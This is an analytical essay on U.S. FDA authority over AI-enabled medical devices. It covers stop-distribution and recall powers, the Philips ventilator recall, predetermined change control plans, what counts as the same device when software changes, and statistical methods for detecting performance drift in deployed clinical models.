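A hold prohibits an investigation, which the FDA's rules define as research involving human subjects to determine whether a device is safe or effective. A hospital that buys a cleared X-ray tool and uses it in ordinary care is not conducting an investigation, so a hold would not apply. Even a hold on a study under a surveillance order would stop the study but not sales, and the FDA would lose the data it had asked for.

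The FDA's closest equivalent to a clinical hold for a device already on sale is the stop-distribution order in section 518(e), part of the U.S. Code's *Notification and other remedies*. If the FDA finds a "reasonable probability" that a device would cause death or serious harm to health, it must order the company to stop distributing it immediately and to tell health professionals and facilities to stop using it. The company can have a hearing afterward, and the FDA can then expand the order into a recall.

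The Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Recall Authority* defines "reasonable probability" as more likely than not. It counts long-term injury as serious harm but excludes injuries that are temporary, reasonably reversible and not life-threatening. It doesn't specify whether the FDA should consider the probability for one patient or for everyone who might encounter the device. If a flaw seriously harms one patient in 1,000, any particular patient is very unlikely to be harmed, but the chance that at least one of 2,000 patients suffers serious harm is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

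The 50% threshold makes more sense as the chance that at least one person exposed is harmed, because hardly any device would exceed it for each patient. Wide use then makes the threshold easier to meet, and the hard part is proving that the device caused the harm. A hold doesn't require this calculation. In a trial with 200 subjects, the same flaw would have only about an 18% chance of seriously harming anyone, but the FDA could still find the risk unreasonable if the subjects had little to gain.

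The regulation first lets the company consult the agency. The statute then requires any hearing to be held within ten days of the order, while the regulation allows ten working days. After the hearing, the FDA has 15 working days to decide whether to order a recall. The order to stop distribution can take effect at once, but a recall order may take another five weeks. A recall order cannot require the company to take devices back from individual patients, but it must provide for warning them.

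Congress wrote this power in 1990 with physical products in mind. It is unclear whether an order to stop "distribution" would require a company to switch off software that it runs on its own servers for hospitals that already subscribe. Instructing the hospitals to stop using the software should have much the same effect as switching it off. UpDoc's patients use its software at home, so the FDA would have to rely more on their doctors and on warnings.

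Section 518 also contains two milder remedies. A notification order requires a company or others to warn people about an "unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public health". The FDA must find that the warning is necessary to eliminate the risk and that the Act offers no more practical way to do so. If a warning would not be enough, the agency can order the company to submit a plan to repair or replace the device or refund its price. For this, it must first offer a hearing and then make four findings:

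- The device presents an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.
- There are reasonable grounds to believe that the device fell short of the state of the art when the company designed or made it.
- There are reasonable grounds to believe that careless installation, maintenance, repair or use by someone else did not cause the risk.
- A warning alone would not eliminate the risk, and repair, replacement or a refund is necessary.

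The finding about the state of the art could be a serious obstacle with AI-enabled devices, because a device could become dangerous through drift even if the company had designed and made it properly. The FDA might then be able to order a warning or stop distribution, but not force the company to repair the model.

To ban a device under section 516, the FDA must issue a regulation and find substantial deception or an "unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury". If different labeling could solve the problem, the FDA must first give the manufacturer time to relabel the device. The public normally has at least 60 days to comment on a proposed ban, but the FDA can make the ban effective immediately if it finds a direct and substantial danger to health. Since December 2022, the FDA has also been able to ban a device for one intended use and leave its other uses legal. That could suit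 software with several functions, such as a program that reads both chest and bone X-rays but is dangerous only when used on chest X-rays.

The FDA can also suspend or withdraw premarket approval under section 515(e) of the Act. To suspend an approval, the agency must offer a hearing and then find a reasonable probability that continued distribution would cause death or serious harm. After a suspension, it must move quickly to withdraw the approval. It can withdraw an approval on wider grounds, including new information showing that there is no longer reasonable assurance that the device is safe or effective. A loss of accuracy could meet that test without proof that anyone was injured. But these powers apply only to devices with premarket approval, so they do not cover the great majority of AI-enabled devices.

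| Power | Legal threshold | What the FDA must show | Hearing | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical hold, 520(g)(8) | Unreasonable risk to trial subjects | The risk, with the specific information behind the finding | None required | Immediate; 30 days to answer a request to lift it |
| Notification order, 518(a) | Unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health | The risk, and that a warning is necessary and no other remedy is more practical | None required, but the FDA must consult those who will give the warning | No fixed timetable |
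| Repair, replacement or refund order, 518(b) | Unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, with evidence of poor design or manufacture | All four findings | Before | No fixed timetable; the company must also prepare a plan |
| Stop-distribution order, 518(e) | Death or serious harm more likely than not | That the device would cause the harm | After | Immediate once issued; a recall order may take five more weeks |
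| Ban, 516 | Substantial deception, or unreasonable and substantial risk of illness or injury | The deception or risk, based on all available data | Public comment; for an immediate ban, a hearing after | At least 60 days for comments, unless the danger justifies an immediate ban |
| Suspension of approval, 515(e) | Reasonable probability of death or serious harm | That continued distribution would cause the harm | Before | No fixed timetable |
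| Withdrawal of approval, 515(e) | Several grounds, including no reasonable assurance of safety or effectiveness | That a listed ground applies | Before | No fixed timetable |

The FDA bears the burden of proof under each of these powers, whereas the manufacturer bears it before sale. If the evidence about a marketed device is unclear, the device normally stays on sale.

The FDA rarely orders recalls. The trade magazine 24x7 reported GAO's finding that the FDA had used its mandatory recall power only four times since 1990. Companies recalled 3,934 devices in fiscal years 2020 to 2024, all voluntarily, according to GAO's *Medical Device Recalls* (2025). Manufacturers identified 96% of those recalls and the FDA identified 4%.

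These figures may understate the power's effect, because a manufacturer may recall a device voluntarily if it expects FDA to order a recall otherwise. A voluntary recall also avoids the need for a hearing. But FDA officials told GAO that they could not require manufacturers to adopt the agency's recommendations on how to carry out certain recalls. A company can stop sales promptly and still do a poor job of warning patients or replacing their devices.

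### The Philips breathing machines

Philips Respironics made ventilators and machines that keep people's airways open while they sleep. The foam used to reduce their noise could break down, and users might then inhale particles or harmful gases. Philips began a voluntary recall on 14 June 2021. The FDA says 15 million devices were affected worldwide.

In July 2021, the FDA classified the Philips recall as Class I, its most serious category. Class I means a reasonable probability of serious harm or death, which is almost the same wording as the threshold for a stop-distribution order. But Philips had already announced the recall, and telling all patients to stop using their machines at once could have injured or killed some who had no replacement.

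Many patients had not heard about Philips's recall, and the FDA judged the company's efforts to inform them inadequate. On 10 March 2022, almost nine months after the recall started, the agency ordered Philips to notify users, suppliers and health care providers. Michael Heyl, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells, told MedTech Dive that such orders were "fairly rare" because the FDA usually tries to settle its concerns by talking with the manufacturer.

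On 2 May 2022, the FDA proposed a second order, which would have required Philips to submit a plan for repairs, replacements or refunds. The FDA's letter (2022) shows how much evidence the four findings can require, citing laboratory tests, a factory inspection and Philips's own assessments of the danger. Philips had rated the probability of harm from the foam as "remote", but had also acknowledged that patients might not recognize the harm or connect it with the machine. The FDA argued that some of the company's reasons for discounting unfavorable tests were unpersuasive.

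The FDA used what Philips had known as evidence that the machines fell short of the state of the art. The company had confirmed 110 complaints about crumbling foam from 2014 to 2017. Tests in 2016 had found that the foam resisted heat and humidity poorly and that another type did far better. The proposed order covered only machines made after November 2015, the month of an email about a maintenance procedure that a related company had introduced because of such complaints. A patient with an older machine could face the same danger but would not be covered.

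Philips had seven days to request a hearing. The FDA never issued the order, but on 9 April 2024 a federal court entered a consent decree, a binding settlement. The decree required a plan to provide new or repaired machines, with partial refunds for some models, and it restricted production and sales at several factories. According to the FDA, the plan was meant to give patients the relief the agency had sought through the proposed order. The settlement came 23 months after the proposal and nearly three years after the recall began.

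Formal powers over a marketed device can therefore be slow even when the regulator has strong evidence and the manufacturer has already agreed to a recall. Some of the delay, however, came from the time needed to manufacture replacements and repair kits. By May 2022, Philips had produced more than 2.2 million of them, according to MedTech Dive, but more than five million machines needed to be replaced or repaired. A software company could send out a corrected version without manufacturing anything, but it would still need to know that the correction worked.

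A regulator can stop a dangerous product only after it learns of the danger. ProPublica and its reporting partners found that Philips had received thousands more complaints before the recall without notifying the FDA. A clinical hold also depends on the regulator learning of the danger, but harms should be easier to notice in a trial because it has a defined group of subjects, named investigators and a monitoring plan.

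### A silent test, a hospital's own tool and a partial release

In a silent test, a hospital runs the X-ray tool on patients' images as they arrive but hides the scores from clinicians. This is research on the tool's accuracy, so it can count as an investigation, but it can fall under the exemption for noninvasive diagnostic tests because nobody uses the scores to make a diagnosis. The FDA might still be able to stop the test, since section 520(g)(8) does not expressly limit holds to trials that need the agency's permission. But it would have to find an unreasonable risk to the subjects, and a score that no clinician sees cannot change their care. The scores could affect care if a researcher began phoning wards about patients with high scores. The exemption also covers only diagnostic devices, so a silent test of software that calculates insulin doses would probably need an ethics board's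 approval, even if nobody saw the doses.

A hospital's own tool is harder to classify. Suppose a hospital's data team builds a program to predict which patients will develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and nurses use its alerts to decide whom to check first. If the hospital runs a study to test whether the program is safe or effective, it becomes the sponsor of an investigation, and the FDA can impose a hold. If the hospital puts the program into use without such a study, there may be no investigation for the FDA to put on hold.

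The FDA's powers over marketed products do not fit this program well either. Notification and repair orders apply only to devices in interstate commerce for commercial distribution, and the hospital does not sell the program. The statute does not repeat that condition for stop-distribution orders, so the FDA could argue that it can order the hospital to stop using the program. The hospital could reply that it distributes nothing and is only practicing medicine. The exemption for custom devices would not resolve the dispute, because it covers only rare conditions and no more than five units of a device type a year. The FDA may therefore have clearer power to stop the program at a hospital that studies it carefully than at one that installs it without a study.

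In the third case, a partial release, the maker of the X-ray tool sends a new version to 5% of its hospitals and compares the results with those of the old version. If the change is large enough to need a new 510(k), the new version is unauthorized, and the comparison is a trial that the FDA can put on hold.

If the change does not need a new 510(k), the company could lawfully send the new version to every hospital, so it can also send it to 5% of them. The FDA's rules exempt studies of a cleared device that hospitals use as the label directs, so a hold would be legally doubtful, and the agency would probably have to meet the higher threshold for a stop-distribution order. A separate exemption covers tests of modifications, but only if the test does not put subjects at risk and is not meant to determine safety or effectiveness. A test of which color radiologists prefer for the alert box could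 qualify, but a test of whether the new version misses fewer collapsed lungs could not.

The FDA's power to stop the partial release therefore depends on how much the new version differs from the one it cleared. The company is the first to judge the size of the change, and so whether it is running a trial.

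## What counts as the same device when software changes

The law has always allowed manufacturers to change a medical device after the FDA authorizes it. They fix faults, replace parts and improve designs, and many of these changes need no permission. But the rules are based on the assumption that manufacturers make changes one at a time and assess each one before release. Surveillance orders depend on this assumption too, because a study can take years and its results are useful only if people can tell which product they describe.

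### When a change needs a new submission

The main rule for a device with 510(k) clearance is 21 CFR 807.81(a)(3), which FDA guidance quotes as covering a device already on sale "but that is about to be significantly changed or modified". As with UpDoc, the company that sells the device must submit a new 510(k) before releasing a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or that greatly alters the intended use. An improvement can trigger the rule, just as a new risk can. Retraining the chest X-ray tool to catch more collapsed lungs changes its effectiveness, unlike correcting a spelling mistake in a menu.

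The rule for devices with premarket approval, 21 CFR 814.39, is stricter. According to the FDA's *PMA Supplements and Amendments*, a company must get a supplement to its application approved before it makes any change that affects safety or effectiveness, unless the agency has allowed another type of submission. The effect does not have to be significant.

When a manufacturer changes its own device, it can sometimes make the new submission in a shorter form, the Special 510(k), if well-established methods exist for evaluating the change. Innolitics counted 12 Special 510(k)s among the AI-enabled devices authorized between April and June 2026. Half took 29 days or less, compared with a median of 170.5 days for ordinary 510(k)s. Lunit, which makes software for reading mammograms, used this route to change both its model and the model's outputs. The ordinary rules can therefore accommodate a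 few important versions a year, but they would be a poor fit for monthly releases, since twelve 29-day reviews add up to 348 days.

The codes that identify devices are also based on the assumption that changes come in steps. Part of each code, the device identifier, specifies the version or model, which the eCFR's *Unique Device Identification* defines as all devices whose specifications, performance, size and composition are "within limits set by the labeler", usually the manufacturer. If a change creates a new version or model, the labeler must assign a new identifier. A labeler that sets wide limits can release many updates under the old one. In a stricter sense, a version is one fixed state of the software and ends when anything that affects its outputs changes. A version in this sense might last only a week, even though the identifier on the label stays the same for years.

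### What section 515C allows

In December 2022 Congress added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which gives the FDA express authority to approve or clear change plans. Once the agency has authorized a plan, the manufacturer can make the changes in it without another submission. The FDA added this exception to both modification rules in its *Medical Devices; Technical Amendments* (2024). Section 515C covers all devices, according to FDA slides.

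The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* allows a plan for changing a device only if the device remains safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A company therefore cannot sell an inadequate device on the promise that updates will fix it. A cleared device must also remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

Another company that wants to use the device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version changed under the plan. Without this rule, companies could build on one another's unreviewed changes, and new products could move steadily further from anything the agency had examined. A changed version can become a predicate once the FDA clears it in a later submission.

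Section 515C also lets the FDA require that a plan include performance requirements, labeling, and notification if the device does not function as intended, though it does not specify whom the company must notify. These terms could still be valuable for monitoring, because the FDA usually cannot make a surveillance study a condition of 510(k) clearance. However, they apply only to companies that ask for a plan.

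### The three parts of a change plan

The FDA's current guidance for AI-enabled devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. The December 2024 edition calls these parts the description of modifications, the modification protocol and the impact assessment. Guidance does not bind companies, but a plan becomes binding once the FDA authorizes it. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) explains that the plan becomes part of the device's description, so the company must carry out updates exactly as specified.

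One hypothetical example in the 2024 edition is software that sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms.

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. It also specifies how often updates will happen, whether people or software will make them, and whether every copy will change in the same way. In the plan for the alarm, the manufacturer would promise fewer false alarms and limit any loss of sensitivity (the share of real emergencies the software detects).

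Suppose the original software detects 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of at most two percentage points. Because a score just above 88% in one test could be partly luck, the manufacturer calculates a confidence interval, a range of values that fit the test data reasonably well, and the whole range has to be above 88%. An estimate of 89% fails if its interval runs from 87% to 91%, but passes if a much larger test narrows the interval to between 88.2% and 89.8%.

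The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will carry out and test each change. It covers four subjects:

- **Data:** how the company will collect new data and keep the test cases away from the people who develop the model.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what will prompt retraining, such as signs of drift.
- **Performance evaluation:** the design of the tests, the statistics and the pass marks.
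- **Updates:** how the company will release a new version, inform users and monitor the results.

If a new version fails its tests and the company cannot trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan, it must record the failure and not release that version.

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original and the version before it. The comparison with the original matters because small losses can add up. If each update to the alarm software were allowed to lose two percentage points of sensitivity relative to the previous version, five updates could reduce its sensitivity from 90% to 80% without failing a test.

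The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, first alone and then combined with the others. For example, a slightly less sensitive alarm and a short delay that filters out false alarms may each be acceptable, but together they could leave a nurse too little time to act.

### What a plan cannot cover

A plan must keep a device within its intended use and, in general, within its indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is for. The FDA recommends that a plan list a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. A promise to "adopt better models as they become available" would probably be too vague.

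The agency's examples show which changes a plan allows. In one, retrained alarm software turns out to predict instability before it begins, which the earlier version could not do. The company needs a new submission before it can claim this ability because its plan has no method for testing predictions. In another, software that analyzes photographs of skin may move to new smartphones if their cameras meet the plan's specifications. It may not switch to a heat-sensing camera, which the plan does not mention, and the company may not release a version for patients because the FDA reviewed one for doctors.

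A company that makes a significant change outside its plan will probably need a new submission, and changing the plan itself generally requires one too. Departing from an authorized plan generally makes the device "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can then seek a seizure or an injunction.

### Two authorized plans

According to the FDA's public summary of UpDoc's clearance, the company's plan for future changes includes a category for additional insulin products. UpDoc can therefore add an insulin product without a new 510(k) if the change meets the plan's conditions.

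Replacing the language model would fall outside the plan, so the company would have to judge whether the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. It would be hard to argue that it couldn't, because a new model could make new mistakes in interpreting patients' reports, and the tests on the dose calculation would not catch them.

Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a form of lung scarring with no known cause, has already changed under a plan that the FDA authorized together with the original device through the De Novo route. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes the update to its diagnostic model. The developers used separate groups of patients for retraining, tuning and testing. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for overall sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without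 the disease whom the software correctly clears), and to perform acceptably against the prior version in subgroups of patients.

The fixed overall targets prevent a gradual decline in average performance. The subgroup check is weaker if "the prior version" always means the latest one, because small losses, for example among older patients, could build up over several updates.

Most AI-enabled devices have no change plan. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration in 2024* found plans in 28 of the 168 devices it examined (16.7%). Innolitics found that 12 of the 86 authorizations (14%) between April and June 2026 referred to one. One of the 12 was an update to a device whose plan the FDA had already cleared. The two counts may have used different methods, but they don't suggest that plans are becoming more common.

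### Five ways a system can change

The rules work best when a manufacturer decides to change its product and knows when the change will happen. AI systems can also change in other ways.

| Change | Who knows | Rule triggered | Does an existing surveillance order still describe the product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, different patients | Possibly nobody | None | Yes, but the results may not hold for later patients |
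| Retrained version | The manufacturer | New submission if the change is significant, unless a plan covers it | Only if the study includes the new version |
| Continuous learning | The manufacturer, if it collects the data | New submission or a plan, unless the learning is part of the authorized design | Only as a group of copies that differ |
| Supplier updates the foundation model | The supplier, and the manufacturer if told | Probably the ordinary rule, but perhaps too late | In name, but the data may mix two systems |
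| New memory or instructions, same parameters | Perhaps only the user or hospital | Unclear; often none | In name, but perhaps not in behavior |

Suppose the chest X-ray tool detects 95% of collapsed lungs on images from fixed scanners and 80% on images from portable ones. If a hospital takes 20% of its X-rays with portable scanners, and collapsed lungs are equally common on both types of image, the tool detects 92% overall. If the share of portable scans rises to 60%, the overall rate falls to 86%, even though the software has not changed. The hospital may not know that buying more portable scanners lowered the tool's detection rate.

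The 510(k) rule does not apply to drift, because the manufacturer is not about to change anything. A 2025 FDA draft guidance discusses monitoring for drift, according to *From Bench to Bedside*, but even a final version would not bind manufacturers. A surveillance order suits drift fairly well, since the product under study stays the same. However, the study would have to include hospitals where the patients or scanners are changing, and its findings would gradually go out of date.

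The rules were written for retrained versions, and the manufacturer knows exactly when retraining happens. It can submit a new 510(k), use a change plan or decide that the change is too small to need either. If the manufacturer underestimates the change's effect, the FDA may not find out until something goes wrong.

Deciding which software versions a surveillance order should cover is difficult. Tandem's current study of its insulin software specifies version 1.5, so a later version could fall outside it. A study of the whole product line would include later versions, but its patients would be using a mix of versions. Suppose 2,000 patients are divided equally among four versions, and one patient in 500 suffers a certain harm. Researchers would expect about four cases in total but only one for each version, too few to tell whether the latest is more dangerous than the others.

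An adaptive model, which learns continuously in use, may have no release date on which anyone can compare the old version with the new. If its parameters changed after every corrected scan, a busy hospital could go through a hundred versions in a day. When the 2024 guidance came out, Healthcare Dive reported that all AI devices on the market were locked. Adaptive ones still appear to be rare.

Under the 2024 guidance, the FDA will consider plans for models that update automatically, and it suggests that companies limit how far the updates can go. It will also consider local changes, which make copies of a model differ between hospitals or patients, if the plan describes the conditions that call for them.

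A company could fit continuous learning into such a plan by dividing it into separate updates. The X-ray tool might prepare new parameters each night, test them on stored images and install them only if they pass. With such frequent testing, some bad updates will pass by chance. If each harmful update has a 5% chance of passing, and the tool produces 50 of them in a year, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, assuming the results are independent. Using the same stored images every night would increase the risk, since the model could improve on those images without improving on new ones.

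The FDA can also authorize the learning method itself. The iLet insulin software adjusts to each user within fixed limits. The agency cleared those adjustments as part of the design, so they need no new submission. A surveillance study can measure how users of such a device fare as a group, but for a hospital tool, an average could hide a serious failure. If copies at 199 hospitals detect 95% of collapsed lungs and the copy at one hospital detects 50%, the average across the 200 hospitals is still 94.8%.

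A manufacturer may build a diabetes assistant on a large language model that a supplier runs. If the supplier changes the model without changing its name, the assistant may interpret patients differently the next day. The supplier knows about the update, but the manufacturer may not, and the patients almost certainly don't.

The 510(k) rule covers significant changes to a device's components, so a supplier's update to the AI model in a device could require a new submission from the device's manufacturer. But the manufacturer has to submit before the change, which is impossible if it learns of the update afterward. By then it may already be selling an altered device without the clearance it needs. The supplier has no duty under the rule if it sells only a general-purpose model.

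The manufacturer can reduce the problem by running its own copy of the model or by signing a contract that fixes the version and guarantees notice of changes. A change plan might then cover moving to the supplier's next version, keeping the old one in use until the new one passes testing. The FDA could still find such a plan too open-ended, because it expects details of the training data and the retraining method, and the manufacturer may know neither.

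After a model update, a surveillance order would still name the right product, but data from before and after the update would come from two different systems. Researchers could separate the two sets of data only if the software had recorded which model handled each conversation.

**Memory and instructions.** Some AI systems adapt by storing notes about a user or by following editable standing instructions. Adding this stored text, *m*, to the earlier formula gives *y* = *f*(*x*, *m*; θ). When *m* changes, the same input *x* can produce a different output *y* even if the parameters θ stay fixed, so locking the model does not lock the whole system.

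For example, a patient might tell a diabetes assistant that "the usual" means a glucose reading of 120, and the assistant saves this. Six months later the patient's typical reading is 180, but when the patient reports "the usual", the assistant still records 120. Neither the manufacturer nor its supplier has changed anything, and the patient may have forgotten the original conversation.

If the manufacturer rewrites the instructions for every customer, the ordinary rule on modifications should apply. It is less clear whether the rule applies when a hospital edits its own instructions, because the hospital does not sell the device. Notes that the software saves for its own use may trigger no rule, because the 2024 guidance describes continuous learning as automatic modification of "the AI model", and stored notes do not change the model. A surveillance study could cover these changes only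 by keeping a copy of the memory and instructions used for each answer. Otherwise, the data could list two patients as users of the same version even though they received quite different advice.

### Whether change plans already solve the problem

Several writers think change plans largely deal with the difficulty. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* argues that traditional validation assumes a system will stay unchanged, and that the plans replace this with controlled updates. The claim about traditional validation is too strong, since the FDA had rules for modified devices long before section 515C. The more convincing argument for the plans is about delay. Approval can take more than a year for some AI-enabled devices, and manufacturers may have to apply repeatedly as their software improves (Carvalho, 2025). *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper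 from a surgeons' society, warns that without good plans, improvements could be slow to reach patients.

If a company knows how to correct a tool that misses strokes in older people, a six-month review leaves those patients with the faulty version. If the FDA has already accepted a plan for testing updates, the company can release the correction as soon as it passes the plan's tests. The tests also apply to every planned update, whereas under the ordinary rule a company may decide that a change is too small to submit, and the FDA may never see the evidence.

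Plans could also become broader, since under the 2024 guidance more comprehensive testing may support a wider set of changes. A future plan might specify demanding tests and permit any retrained model that passes them, which would cover many changes that nobody could describe in detail beforehand.

The main objection is that a company can't plan for changes it doesn't foresee or test for problems nobody thought to look for. In the FDA's example, the retrained alarm software gained an ability nobody had planned. Another retrained model could just as easily acquire a weakness nobody had planned to test for, such as errors with a type of scanner that the old version handled well.

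Plans also permit changes without requiring them. A company that chooses not to make the changes in its plan has not deviated from it, according to the FDA. A company could have a plan to retrain its model when accuracy falls, then decide that retraining costs too much. Section 515C requires the device to be safe and effective without the planned changes, but the FDA judges this at authorization, and drift may make the device unsafe or ineffective two years later.

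Change plans therefore work well for retrained versions and could work for continuous learning within firm limits. They are much less useful for a supplier's unannounced update or the gradual growth of a system's memory, because the manufacturer may not know that anything has changed. Only about one in seven recent authorizations refers to a plan, so plans have done little so far for most AI-enabled devices.

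### Whether software should count as a device

Kim (2026), in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal), objects to regulating software as a device at all. Congress wrote the main device law in 1976 for physical objects, and the FDA extended it to software in the late 1980s, which Kim compares to classifying methods for peeling potatoes as kitchen appliances. Kim argues that the FDA then made a second mistake by treating AI as ordinary software. Conventional software consists of instructions that people wrote, while a machine-learning model consists of statistical relationships produced by training.

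Kim reports that 96% of AI-enabled devices have reached the market through 510(k) clearance, and argues that its test of substantial equivalence is fundamentally incompatible with machine learning. Kim also criticizes the FDA for shifting its attention from testing before sale to surveillance afterward, given the agency's poor record of surveillance and timely intervention. The low completion rate of surveillance orders supports that criticism.

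Kim's best historical example is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed patients in the 1980s. Its makers reused software from an earlier machine without fully checking that it suited the new one. The danger came from assuming that the software would behave the same way in a different system. A company makes a similar assumption if it puts a new foundation model behind an interface the FDA has already cleared.

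The legal argument is weaker. Congress has since excluded certain software functions from the definition of a device, which would have been unnecessary if software could never be a device. Even Vincent Brannigan, an early critic whom Kim quotes with approval, accepted that software inside a medical device was clearly covered. He objected to including programs that evaluate patients without directly examining or treating them.

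Removing AI from the device rules would also remove it from section 522 and the clinical hold until something replaced them, a gap Kim wants to avoid. The options in the article are reforming the device system, regulating medical AI as a drug, or creating a new FDA center for it. The drug route would probably require more evidence before sale, but it suits changing products poorly, because a drug company has to keep the active ingredient the same from batch to batch and an AI company may want to retrain its model every month.

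## Detecting that a changing system has become worse

The tests in a change plan show how a new version performs before its release. To find out whether it still performs well six months later, someone has to compare its answers with patients' true conditions. That comparison needs enough patients to distinguish a real decline from chance, and if the product changes every few months, each version may be replaced before it has been used on that many.

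### Three kinds of drift

A model learns a link between inputs, such as X-rays, and an outcome, such as a collapsed lung. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) distinguish three changes in the data that can make the model less accurate or less useful.

Covariate shift is a change in the mix of inputs, as when a hospital starts taking more of its X-rays with portable scanners. The relationship between an input and its correct answer stays the same. Analysts measure this shift by comparing inputs from before and after release. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, for instance, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and the analyst works out how often chance alone would produce a gap at least that big. The test doesn't require correct answers, so a hospital can run it every day.

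Monitoring can also raise alarms about changes that don't matter. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health care provider, uses a model to predict which chronically ill patients are likely to need hospital care. According to *A global log for medical AI* (2025), its monitoring system detected a shift in the results of one blood test in mid-2023, caused by a new test kit. The test had little weight in the model, but the same shift in a more important input could have changed patients' scores.

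Label shift is a change in how common the disease is, while patients who have it look the same as before. The model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, but the share of its alerts that are correct changes. For a tool with 90% sensitivity and specificity, about 16% of alerts are correct when 2% of patients have the disease, but only about 8% are correct when 1% have it.

An analyst can estimate this kind of shift without diagnosing anyone. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) describes two main approaches, one of which starts from the model's known error rates. The tool above flags 90% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, so if it flags 12% of all patients, the prevalence should be (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 2.5%. But this works only if the error rates haven't changed. If sensitivity had dropped to 50% while prevalence stayed at 2.5%, the tool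 would flag 11% of patients, and the analyst would wrongly conclude that the disease had become half as common.

Concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes. If a better treatment comes into use, patients with the same test results will die less often, and a model that predicts deaths will overestimate their risk. The inputs may look the same as before, so analysts need outcomes to detect the change. Dolin and colleagues suggest testing for label shift first. If there is none, the analyst compares inputs and outcomes together from before and after release. Label shift and concept drift are much harder to tell apart when they happen at once.

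### Deployed models that lost performance

The US Veterans Health Administration (VA) uses an algorithm to score more than five million patients for their risk of hospital admission or death within 90 days. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025), Kolla, Linn and colleagues applied one version of the algorithm to records of 7.2 million veterans from 2016 to 2021. Among patients with the top tenth of scores, whom several VA programs treat as high risk, 18.3% were admitted to hospital or died within 90 days at the start of the period, compared with 14.3% at the end. The increase in the false positive rate meant 18,288 more false alarms.

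Most of this decline was label shift: the outcome itself became less common. Admissions and deaths fell from 3.8% of patients to 3.0%, mainly during the pandemic. If the algorithm's sensitivity and false positive rate had stayed at their 2016 levels, the lower prevalence alone would have cut the share of top-group patients who were admitted or died from 18.3% to about 15%. The score ranks patients, so it puts about a tenth of them in the top group no matter how many are in danger.

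Whether monitoring would have caught the decline depended heavily on the measure used. A common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a model scores a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who doesn't. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The VA algorithm's AUROC stayed stable, so anyone who watched only that would have seen no problem. The algorithm showed no significant drift before the pandemic, which suggests that a model can hold steady for years and then decline quickly.

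*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four systems in one large health care organization for 18 to 24 months. The systems made about 1.8 million predictions, and all four lost accuracy even though nobody changed the models or their alert thresholds. The AUROC of a system that used scans to predict bad outcomes fell from 0.86 before release to 0.79 after the first six months of use. A diagnostic tool's AUROC fell less, from 0.84 to 0.82.

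Calibration usually failed first. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk have the outcome. One measure is the calibration slope, which is 1 for a well-calibrated model and falls below 1 when high predictions are too high and low ones too low. In the first six months, a sepsis model's AUROC barely moved, from 0.80 to 0.79, but its slope fell from 0.99 to 0.86, and later to 0.69. The model could still rank patients fairly well, but a rule such as "call a doctor if the risk exceeds 20%" would no longer have worked as intended.

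The decline in calibration was much more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in patients' demographics, but this association doesn't establish cause. The study has a single author, who does not name the systems, so outsiders can't check the results against other hospitals' experience.

Some models degrade less. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports only a modest drop in AUROC for a model that predicts deaths after surgery. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against misreading a finding that 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets degraded over time. The combinations came from several fields, so the figure doesn't show what share of medical tools will get worse.

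### Late and missing answers

In the systems that Kopanitsa studied, the correct answer typically arrived after one to three days for a transfer to intensive care, three to 14 days for sepsis, and two to eight weeks for a confirmed diagnosis. Even perfect monitoring of the diagnostic tool would therefore have lagged by weeks.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) examines "selective labels", where outcomes are missing because of earlier decisions. If doctors order a CT scan only when an X-ray tool raises an alert, they will discover its false alarms but few of the cases it missed. The tool's measured sensitivity could look excellent because the calculation leaves out the cases they did not discover.

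Deterioration is hardest to detect when software clears X-rays that no radiologist reads. Hospitals normally check quality by looking for discrepancies between readers, but *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that this is impossible without a second reader. It proposes that radiologists read a random sample of the cleared images.

Radiologists who checked a random sample of cleared images would find very few misses. Suppose a hospital takes 5,000 X-rays a month, 1% of them show the disease, and the tool has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. It clears 4,460 images, five of which show disease. If radiologists read 5% of the cleared images, or 223 a month, they will find a missed case about once every four months. They could find more by concentrating on images for which the tool's confidence was lowest, but they would still overlook any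 misses for which its confidence was high.

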